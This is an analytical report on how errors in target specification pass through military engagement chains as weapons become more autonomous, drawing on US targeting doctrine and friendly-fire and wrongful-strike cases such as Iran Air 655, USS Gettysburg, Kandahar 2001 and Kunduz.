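# How target specification errors pass through weapon engagement chains as autonomy increases

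## What a target specification is and how a weapon comes to act on it

A target specification is a statement, made before firing, of what a weapon may attack. It can be wrong even if every later step works correctly. Suppose an observer reports the grid reference of an enemy mortar in an orchard, and a clerk passes it on to a gun crew. The observer gave the northing, the half of the reference that gives the distance north, as 2346, but the clerk typed 2436. Each unit is ten metres, so the reference now marks a farmhouse 900 metres north of the mortar. The crew fires a guided shell, which lands within two metres of the reference and kills the family in the farmhouse.

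Armies have made mistakes of this kind for as long as they have fired at things out of sight. Machines now do more of the work between the statement and the shot. Software proposes targets, radar computers label aircraft, and some weapons fire at whatever matches a stored description. Each task that passes from a person to a machine removes a chance for somebody to notice the farmhouse. It also removes a chance for a tired or frightened person to make a new mistake, so greater autonomy could in principle raise or lower the number of wrongful strikes.

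### Forms of specification

The grid reference is a specification by position. The shell goes to a place, and whatever stands there takes the blast.

A specification can also name a listed object or person, such as a bridge, a depot or a commander with an entry in a database. The entry includes a claim about what the object or person is or does ("this warehouse stores mortar ammunition") and usually a position. The claim can be false even if the position is accurate to the centimetre, for example if the ammunition was moved out last spring.

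A class description is a set of sensor features, such as speed, course or radar signal, that a machine treats as signs of a target. It does not specify a particular object. For example, an army might use radar to trace shells fired from a valley back to their origin, and order its guns to fire on any origin the radar locates. Whoever gives that order approves attacks on mortars that have not yet arrived, including a friendly one that strays into the valley and fires.

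The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US manual on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders consider for possible action. Under this definition, a warehouse that no longer serves the enemy is no longer a target, even if a database still lists it as one. NATO's definition is broader and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create particular effects. The United States has formally reserved the right to follow its own doctrine.

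Function is also harder to observe than physical characteristics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list physical characteristics that sensors can register, including shape, heat, radar reflection and electronic emissions. They describe functional characteristics as "often difficult to discern", and analysts have to infer them from known facts. Because a class description has to work with what sensors can register, it uses physical features in place of function, and an object can have those features without the function.

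### Specification errors, identification errors and technical failures

A specification error is a mistake in the statement itself, so a weapon that works correctly attacks the wrong thing. The swapped digits are an example. In an identification error, the statement is correct, but a person or machine applies it to the wrong object. For instance, the order is to hit the mortar in the orchard, but the drone operator guiding the shell puts the crosshairs on an irrigation pump. In a technical failure, the statement and the identification are both correct, but the equipment malfunctions, as when a fin jams and the shell lands on the road.

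One way to tell these errors apart is to ask what would have happened if everyone and everything after the specification had performed perfectly. In the case of the swapped digits, the shell would still have hit the farmhouse. Better sensors would help in the pump case and better fins in the road case, but neither would help the family in the farmhouse, and a more accurate shell would make their deaths more certain.

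Real incidents often mix these types of error. Suppose a drone operator checks the farmhouse before the gun fires. Because the operator expects a mortar, they mistake a drainpipe leaning on a wall for one and confirm the target. The specification error has now led to an identification error, and an inquiry that starts from the last person in the chain will find the operator's mistake long before it finds the clerk's.

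The boundary between identification errors and specification errors also moves when a machine takes over a judgement. Suppose a missile crew with orders to shoot down enemy missiles mistakes a friendly jet for one and shoots it down. That is an identification error, and also friendly fire, which investigators call fratricide. Now suppose engineers write the crew's reasoning into software as a rule, "fast, descending, no friendly reply", and a friendly jet with a dead radio matches it. The software shoots down the jet for much the same reason as the crew did, but it has applied its rule correctly. The mistake is now a specification error in the rule, which the engineers wrote months earlier without ever seeing the aircraft.

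### The engagement chain

The engagement chain is the series of steps from finding a possible target to firing on it and assessing the result. US forces divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place this sequence inside a longer planning cycle, which starts with the commander's objectives and includes target development and the choice of weapons. Crews go through the six steps for both planned targets and targets of opportunity, which nobody had scheduled for attack.

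In the find step, sensors detect something and staff decide whether it deserves attention. They may treat it as a potential target that needs quick action, pass it to the slower planning process, recognise it as a target already planned for, or keep looking. If it is not a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as schools and hospitals.

Fixing a target means confirming its identity and determining its location. This step should give staff a position accurate enough for the weapon, an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable, and a positive identification. Positive identification means recognising the target from its observed characteristics, by eye, by its electronic emissions or by other technical means.

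Tracking then keeps sensors on the target until the effect of the attack is known. If two white vans pass under a bridge and the operator follows the wrong one out, a correct specification is now applied to the wrong object. Operators who know they have lost the track have to repeat the fix and perhaps the find, but the loss is dangerous when they do not notice it.

Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. Staff check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when force may be used and against what. They estimate collateral damage, which is incidental harm to people and things that are not lawful targets. They also choose a weapon and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this can take a long time.

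Engaging means passing the order to a crew or weapon and carrying it out. Before firing and throughout the attack, the crew should also perform combat identification, which means characterising the objects around them accurately enough to support the decision to shoot. This last check can catch a specification error if the crew can see the object and knows what should be there.

In the first assessment, assessors confirm that the weapon hit the target and estimate the damage. They compare the strike with the specification. For the farmhouse, a hurried assessor would record a direct hit.

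The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all the steps alone, with a much shorter approval process. For planned targets, the steps confirm decisions that staff have already made, and allies differ on how much identification remains to be done by then. In its reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy holds that targets of opportunity are the only ones for which positive identification always belongs to the execution phase. On that reading, a planned target can be identified before the pilot receives it, and the pilot's job is to deliver the bomb.

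### How a planned target reaches the list

Most of the checking of planned targets therefore happens on the ground, days or months ahead. The fullest public account is edition B of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction to the staffs who prepare targets. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) cites the later edition D, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 2025, marks the current Joint Publication 3-60 as open only to holders of a military access card. Time limits and thresholds may have changed since the public editions, but the school still teaches vetting, validation, list management and the six-step chain.

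Target development is the research in which analysts start from an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, and work down to single buildings, vehicles or people. Each target has an electronic folder with its location, a code for its function, a description and the sources. Much of this information is stored in a shared database that replicates continuously, so an error in one copy spreads to the others.

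Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Under the 2016 instruction, a command sends proposed targets in batches of about 20 to the intelligence agencies, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies have ten working days to respond, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. They examine nine elements, including identity, location, function and sourcing, and each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no intelligence on the target must abstain and say why. If an agency doesn't reply, staff must not record this as an abstention, and must tell the officer who validates the target that the vote is missing.

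These rules are sensible, but the votes may not be independent. Each agency votes within its own discipline, using intelligence it produces itself. If the false claim about the warehouse came from that intelligence, several agreeing votes may amount to one source counted several times. An independent check does not rely on the data or assumptions that produced the specification. Checks that share a source or an assumption can all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

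Not every target goes through vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", but left commanders free to skip it at their own risk. Two years later, in the joint publication, they described it as an optional process for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, and argued against requiring it for all targets because that would exhaust the agencies. The argument about capacity is fair, but it assumes that a commander can tell in advance which targets are likely to be mischaracterised, and a database entry that is wrong but recorded with high confidence does not look risky.

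Validation is a check that attacking a proposed target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a delegated senior officer decides. Each target is validated once for planning and again for engagement. The law of war includes a duty to verify targets, yet the validating officer works largely from the description in the target folder. If the folder describes a building as an enemy ammunition store but it is now a clinic, a lawyer relying on the folder will advise that the army may bomb it, because that advice is correct for an ammunition store.

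Information about a target can also go out of date. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction requires each command to set its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind its listed targets. Once a target passes the limit, it comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Before then, staff should repeat the vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. If a clinic moves into a target unobserved, its arrival will not prompt new vetting before the limit passes. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the instruction's warning, set in bold type, that careless target development "can result in outcomes that have negative strategic repercussions".

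The no-strike list names what forces must not attack, and planners check proposed targets against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the Pentagon's policy on the list. Protection usually depends on function, so a hospital can lose it if troops turn the building into a barracks, and the list needs constant additions and removals. Some entries rest on policy alone, and Germany's reservation to NATO doctrine records that attacking a listed entity therefore does not always break the law. Omissions matter more for specification errors, because the list does not protect a school that is missing from it.

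The coordinates have their own quality control. Analysts choose an aimpoint, the exact spot the weapon should strike. For precision weapons, a certified analyst measures its latitude, longitude and height from imagery, a task called mensuration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the coordinates given to a thousandth of a second of arc, about three centimetres on the ground in latitude, with a statement of the likely error at 90 per cent assurance. They allow only one program for converting between coordinate formats. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets and aimpoints. Rules like these would probably have stopped the clerk's 2436, but they don't help with the clinic, because its coordinates are correct.

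### Air defence

A crew defending a ship or an airfield does not have time to work from target folders. A missile that flies at 600 metres a second and appears on radar at 12 kilometres arrives in 20 seconds. Most of the specification therefore has to be set beforehand, as criteria for what counts as hostile.

The sequence begins with detection, when a radar picks up repeated echoes and a computer joins them into a track, a running record of one object's position, height, speed and course. The crew or the computer then classifies the object by comparing its track with known patterns. A steep, very fast descent suggests a ballistic missile, while a steady climb along a published air route suggests an airliner. Radar emissions from an aircraft may also reveal its type.

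The crew can also query the object by radio, using identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, with a coded reply if the aircraft is military. Despite the system's name, a valid answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is poor evidence of an enemy. A friendly transponder may have broken down, carry the wrong code or be switched off, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. Airliners answer civil queries and have no military code.

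When an aircraft does not answer an identification query, the crew's response depends on the rules of engagement and the orders in force. Under the order that US and NATO forces call "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to objects they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" to self-defence or a direct order. Crews may therefore fire on an aircraft under one order that they would leave alone under another, even if the radar picture is the same. The choice of order is part of the target specification because it determines whether uncertainty about identity puts the aircraft or the defending force at greater risk.

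The last step is the order to fire, which comes from the officer with the authority to give it or, if the crew has switched the system to an automatic mode, from the computer.

### Degrees of human control

That switch separates three degrees of human control. In the first, a person must approve each shot, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". In the second, the machine selects and fires by itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. In the third, no person acts after activation. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the term covers a weapon whose supervisor never intervenes as well as one with no supervisor. The degrees describe how a weapon is used more than its hardware, since one system may offer several modes.

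Even when nobody is in or on the loop, people have written the description of the target class and chosen where, when and for how long to activate the weapon. Once the weapon is active, nobody is in a position to notice if the description also fits something like a school bus.

The power to stop a machine is useful only if there is enough time to use it. In the 20-second case, a supervisor has to see the track, doubt the label, find a reason for the doubt and act before the system fires, which will be well before the missile arrives. If the supervisor does nothing, the shot goes ahead. Requiring a person to approve each shot has a real advantage, because the system can't fire if that person does nothing. But an approver who sees only a symbol marked "hostile missile" has to rely on the label without seeing the object. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence,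 instead of checking for oneself, weakens approval further. The information on the screen may matter as much for catching specification errors as the ability to approve or stop a shot.

### Why a written rule is reused

A crew's decision to fire at one aircraft covers only that aircraft. The next one requires a new decision, perhaps by another crew that is better rested or has a better view. People write a rule so that nobody has to decide each time. The rule applies to every object that matches it, on every launcher that carries the software, for as long as it stays in force. A database entry falls somewhere between the two, since planners can copy it into several plans or order a second strike on it.

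Reusing one rule across many engagements changes the pattern of mistakes even where the average number stays the same. Suppose ten friendly aircraft of an unusual type each fly past a different crew, and each crew has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly shooting its aircraft down. The expected loss is 0.1 aircraft, and the chance of losing two or more is about 0.4 per cent. If a single rule with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about that type replaces the crews, the expected loss is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all ten unless somebody steps in. This comparison slightly understates the crews' risk of multiple losses, because it treats their mistakes as independent when they share training, equipment and rumours.

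Using the same rule in every launcher makes a fault easier to correct once someone has found it. A corrected rule can reach every launcher with the next software update, while retraining ten crews takes months and works better on some than on others. The number of objects that match the faulty rule before the update depends on how quickly they arrive and on whether anyone recognizes the first wrong shot as an error.

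## Aircraft misidentified by people: Iran Air 655, USS Gettysburg and Kuwait

Like machines, people can repeat a mistake, at least for a few minutes. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American jet returning to its carrier, narrowly missed another and targeted a third. Cases like this provide a baseline for judging automatic weapons. Iran Air 655 is the oldest of them and the best documented.

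### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner and killed everyone on it. Fighter jets used the same airport, and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded the path of every aircraft it tracked and many of the buttons that operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony almost second by second. The recordings and testimony differ on most of the important facts in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding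 the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder replies | Code 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use, for the whole flight; nothing in Mode II, which is military | Code 1100 in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters; code 6675 in Mode III |
| Height around the firing order | About 12,400 feet and climbing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet and descending |
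| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre line | Veering towards the American ships |

The military code probably came from a parked aircraft. A sailor queried the airliner as it left the runway, using equipment that received replies from one area at a time. He had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and that the weather that day could have carried its signal unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and an operator attached that label to the track on the ship's large screens.

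Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency while busy with the climb and air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The mistake about height came much later. The captain, William Rogers, received correct heights until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Around then, a petty officer who coordinated the air picture began to call out a falling height, although his own console would have shown it rising. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for height, or that he may have confused the two figures on his console.

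Another explanation involves the track number, the label that Aegis gives each object. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, the Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and when the system matched the two tracks it kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British warship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in the history *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was an accurate report about the strike aircraft rather than the airliner.

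Fogarty does not record this exchange. He also ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out somebody asking about the old number. The tapes give Cox's version some support. About two minutes before the Vincennes fired its missiles, one of its operators selected 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number at the time was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. This doesn't establish what Rogers asked or heard. The reused number also can't explain everything the crew remembered. Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

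The crew was ready to believe the reports of a descent, whatever started them. Intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and at least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas eight days before the shootdown. An Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, the Stark, the year before. Medical officers who advised Fogarty described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously bend new information to fit. One officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the true altitude available on his console but did not check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", by which he meant colleagues he had found reliable.

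The Sides, about 18 miles away, could have provided an independent check. Its captain had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter's radar signals. According to Cox, the captain took it for an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its far better radar, had better information. The Vincennes's Aegis system did have better information, but the people in charge of the ship were relying on spoken reports.

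Pentagon officials then repeated the crew's account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### How much of the error was in the orders

The identification error also involved a very broad class description. The task force's standing orders told ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas that day. Flight 655 received the label soon after take-off. The label did not by itself permit an attack, because the rules of engagement required positive identification unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But it led the crew to start by presuming the aircraft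 was an enemy and look for reasons to think otherwise.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the later mistakes mattered. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In his view, the order and the circumstances were the main causes, and an accurate reading of the screens would probably have changed nothing. Fogarty wrote that a captain who relied only on the system's data "might not have engaged". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. He also promised to correct the order about tracks from Iran.

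Fogarty and Crist have a slightly stronger case here. Rogers had told his superiors that he meant to fire at 20 miles, and they agreed on condition that he warned the aircraft first. When the airliner reached 20 miles, he held fire because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. He was evidently still open to evidence that the aircraft was not a threat, and a steady climb would have added to that evidence. But an attacker can also climb along an airway, and Rogers had less than five minutes in all to assess the threat while fighting gunboats.

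Some modest automation would probably have helped. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the identification query follow the track an operator selects, which would have removed the likely source of the false military code. He also asked it to reconsider the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. Neither change would have given the computer a role in the decision to fire.

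### Rules that Aegis crews set in advance

Aegis can also act without waiting for an operator, under rules called doctrine statements. Each statement specifies conditions, such as range, height and speed, and an action the system takes when a track meets them. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, describes the general method, in which crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings. The action may be as minor as a query or an alert, or it may be a missile launch if the crew has activated a statement for that purpose.

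The U.S. Department of Defense lists the statements active on the Vincennes that morning, with some details blacked out. One made the system query tracks beyond five miles once a minute. Others alerted operators to inbound aircraft at set distances. Another labelled an unidentified track as an assumed enemy if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. This automatic rule, whose conditions no Airbus could meet, was far narrower than the written order for assuming an enemy, which covered anything that came out of Iran.

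It is less clear who approves such statements. Fogarty does not name the person who approved each one. A previous captain had signed the ship's battle doctrine, which set out how the crew should fight. Rogers's standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf, to release weapons. Under those orders, it would make little sense for a more junior operator to activate a statement that launches missiles, so the captain presumably approved these statements.

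Automatic fire could have saved Flight 655 or destroyed it sooner, depending on the rule the system followed. If the crew had turned Rogers's stated intention into a rule, the system would have fired at any assumed enemy that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles. It would have launched the missiles about a minute and a half sooner than Rogers did, because the rule did not account for his doubt about the missing radar signals. If the rule had also required a military reply that the system itself had matched to the track, the system would have held its fire, because Aegis never matched one to Flight 655.

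Expecting an attack would also have influenced the people who wrote the rule, since they would have read the same intelligence warnings as the crew. They would have had more time to think and could have compared the rule's conditions with an airline timetable before the shooting started. But they would also have had to foresee an airliner flying into a gun battle.

### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, misidentified aircraft from its own side. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024 the carrier Harry S. Truman was recovering its jets in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group. The Navy released its investigation report in December 2025, and most of the times below come from Air Force Times's account of it.

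| Time, 21 December (Zulu, or GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier group launches its strikes on Yemen. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network over which ships and jets share their positions, is down. |
| Before 23:25 | Jets return to the carrier. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg come to believe that all friendly aircraft have landed. |
| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at a Super Hornet that its crew has taken for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two aircrew eject before the missile arrives. |
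| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks where staff had identified a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us." |
| By 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires at a second Super Hornet. The missile passes one or two aircraft lengths behind it. |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gives no order to hold or cease fire. |

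The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Air Force Times does not report when this happened or why the crew held fire, so its account does not establish that anyone had noticed the mistake.

The five minutes are the most troubling part of the record. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Howard Altman reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This fits the finding that the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order, if the calls came from people without the authority to give one. In either case, recognising the error and stopping the fire were separate tasks. The lawyer saw friendly tracks within about a minute of the first shot, but this did not lead to an order to stop.

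The crew had some reason to expect missiles. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who told The War Zone that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. The crew also lacked much of the information that would have identified the jets. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes displaying stale information, and the people on watch did not know that it wasn't working. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The two Super Hornets therefore appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for missiles.

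The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) includes a statement that no mechanical failures contributed. This statement is hard to reconcile with the article's account of the IFF fault, unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

Limited training had left the crew poorly prepared to work around these faults. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days. The crew had no part in planning that night's strikes, and according to The Aviationist, members of the watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return. The watch was also changing over as the jets came back.

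U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a decision is wrong. The investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy "relieved" him, a word that can also describe a routine handover, and Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* maintains that the Navy did not fire him.

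More automation could have helped if it had kept the friendly labels on the screen or warned the crew that the IFF was failing. The warning seems particularly valuable, because a crew that knows its IFF is down has reason to distrust an "unknown" label, and the investigators wrote of a "false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working. Station HYPO argues that the radar-sharing network, which was also down, would have removed any chance of friendly fire if it had been working. That is probably too strong, since the crew would still have had to notice and believe what the network displayed.

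An automatic firing rule that engaged any unidentified object flying low towards the carrier could have matched all three jets, because the computer would have lacked a friendly reply, just as the crew did. Tight limits on target speed might have excluded a jet slowing down to land. Without them, the launcher could also have fired on the third jet and on any others that arrived during the five minutes when nobody gave the order to stop.

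The IFF fault was partly a software problem. Navy officials told The War Zone that they had found it beyond the cruisers, "across the board", and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

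Central Command did not name the weapon, and whether the case belongs with the Vincennes and the Gettysburg depends on which weapon it was. The Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with an initial report who blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 for all three losses. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the incident, said that a Patriot missile battery was generally suspected, but did not name anyone who suspected it. Patriot is highly automated and was involved in two shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003, as the think tank CNAS notes. If a pilot misjudged what he saw, the error was one of identification, but if a battery's software correctly applied a faulty class description, it was one of specification.

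In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet to avoid detection. They claimed the raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) treats the single-fighter account as uncorroborated. The interview adds little support for it, since the men had an obvious interest in claiming credit and could have taken the detail about a single fighter from the American press.

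Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, counts all three F-15E losses as friendly fire. No final finding on the cause appears to be public.

If the newspaper's sources are right, one pilot misidentified three aircraft in the same way in quick succession, much as the Gettysburg's crew repeated its mistake. But a pilot has only a few missiles, and the next pilot may judge the situation differently.

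Automation might have prevented the Kuwaiti shootdowns by blocking a launch at any aircraft that gave a valid friendly reply. That would have worked only if the F-15Es were transmitting and the Kuwaiti equipment could read the reply, and neither point is public. Otherwise, a weapon set to fire when it received no readable reply could have destroyed the same three jets, perhaps faster.

US forces had another such loss on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after drone and missile attacks in the area. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The assessment does not explain how the targeting went wrong, and the full investigation is still under way.

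## Wrong positions: Kandahar 2001, Kunduz 2015 and Flight 752 in 2020

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg misidentified the aircraft they were tracking. People can also know what they want to hit but be wrong about where it is. Weapons accept any position in the correct format, so a wrong number can pass through much of the engagement chain before anyone questions it. Wrong positions or directions contributed to attacks on American and Afghan troops in 2001, a hospital in 2015 and an airliner in 2020. In all three cases, someone on the attacking side had, or could probably have obtained, information that would have exposed the mistake.

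### A battery change north of Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces and their Afghan allies were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. With them was Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader. An American air controller, who directed aircraft onto targets from the ground, asked a B-52 bomber to strike a Taliban outpost. The bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which hit the Americans and their Afghan allies instead.

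Loeb's (2002) Washington Post report *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* traced the mistake to the controller's GPS receiver, which could display its own coordinates or calculate those of a distant target. Minutes earlier, the controller had used it to calculate the outpost's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so the controller did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the battery died. When the controller replaced the battery, the receiver came back on showing its own location, as programmed. The controller did not realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same explanation, adding that the controller had failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the batteries.

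By Loeb's count, the bomb killed three Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan fighters, and injured 20 Americans and 18 Afghans. Some later accounts put the Afghan death toll at about 20.

The change of format may have made the mistake harder to spot. Suppose the outpost was at latitude 31 degrees 45 minutes 30 seconds, and the controller was a kilometre south of it. In decimal degrees, the outpost's latitude is 31.7583 and the controller's is 31.7493. A controller who remembered "45 minutes 30 seconds" from the first strike would have had to convert between formats to see that 31.7493 was wrong. In the old format, the receiver would have shown 44 minutes 58 seconds, which the controller could have compared directly with the remembered figure.

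Comparing the target's position with the controller's own would have caught the error without any arithmetic, because the two were the same. Military officials told the Christian Science Monitor (*Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*) that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres, from a bomb of that size. The controller could also have checked the display against the recorded figure, or against a rough idea of how far away the Taliban were. The bomber's crew had the last chance to notice, just before releasing the bomb, but they could have made a similar check only if they knew where the troops were. Neither newspaper reports whether they did.

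Reading the coordinates back would probably not have helped. In a read-back, the receiver repeats the numbers and the sender confirms them, which catches misheard or mistyped digits. But the bomber's crew seem to have heard the controller correctly, and the controller would naturally have checked their reply against the same display. The controller needed a plausibility check, which compares the coordinates with something known separately, such as the target's rough distance and direction.

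The official who explained the incident to Loeb called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and blamed poor training. Training would help, but the receiver's design seems at least as important. The receiver starts up with its own location, which is useful for navigation but dangerous when people also use the device to aim bombs. If it required the user to confirm "this is your own position" after every restart, a controller would not have to remember the default in a firefight.

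The evidence for this account is fairly thin. Loeb relied on one unnamed senior defence official, and US Central Command declined to comment because it was still reviewing its investigation. The Los Angeles Times attributes its version to defence officials, who may have included the same person. The two papers also differ on the controller's qualifications, with Loeb describing a combat controller and the Los Angeles Times a less trained airman from a tactical air control party. If the Los Angeles Times is right, the official's point about training is somewhat stronger.

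The physical evidence fits the explanation reasonably well. The *Christian Science Monitor* gave the bomb's expected accuracy as 13 metres. Officials at a Pentagon briefing on the day of the strike, summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, said the bomb exploded about 100 metres from the troops, whereas Loeb wrote that it landed on their command post. Both accounts put it much closer to the Americans than any target should have been.

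### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon at it, attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The air controller had passed on the correct coordinates of the intended target. US investigators found that the attack killed at least 30 people. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

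The intended target was the former headquarters of Afghanistan's intelligence service, about 400 metres away. Afghan forces believed that insurgents were using it and planned to clear it that night. According to US Central Command's account of the investigation, *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew that the gunship was firing on a hospital.

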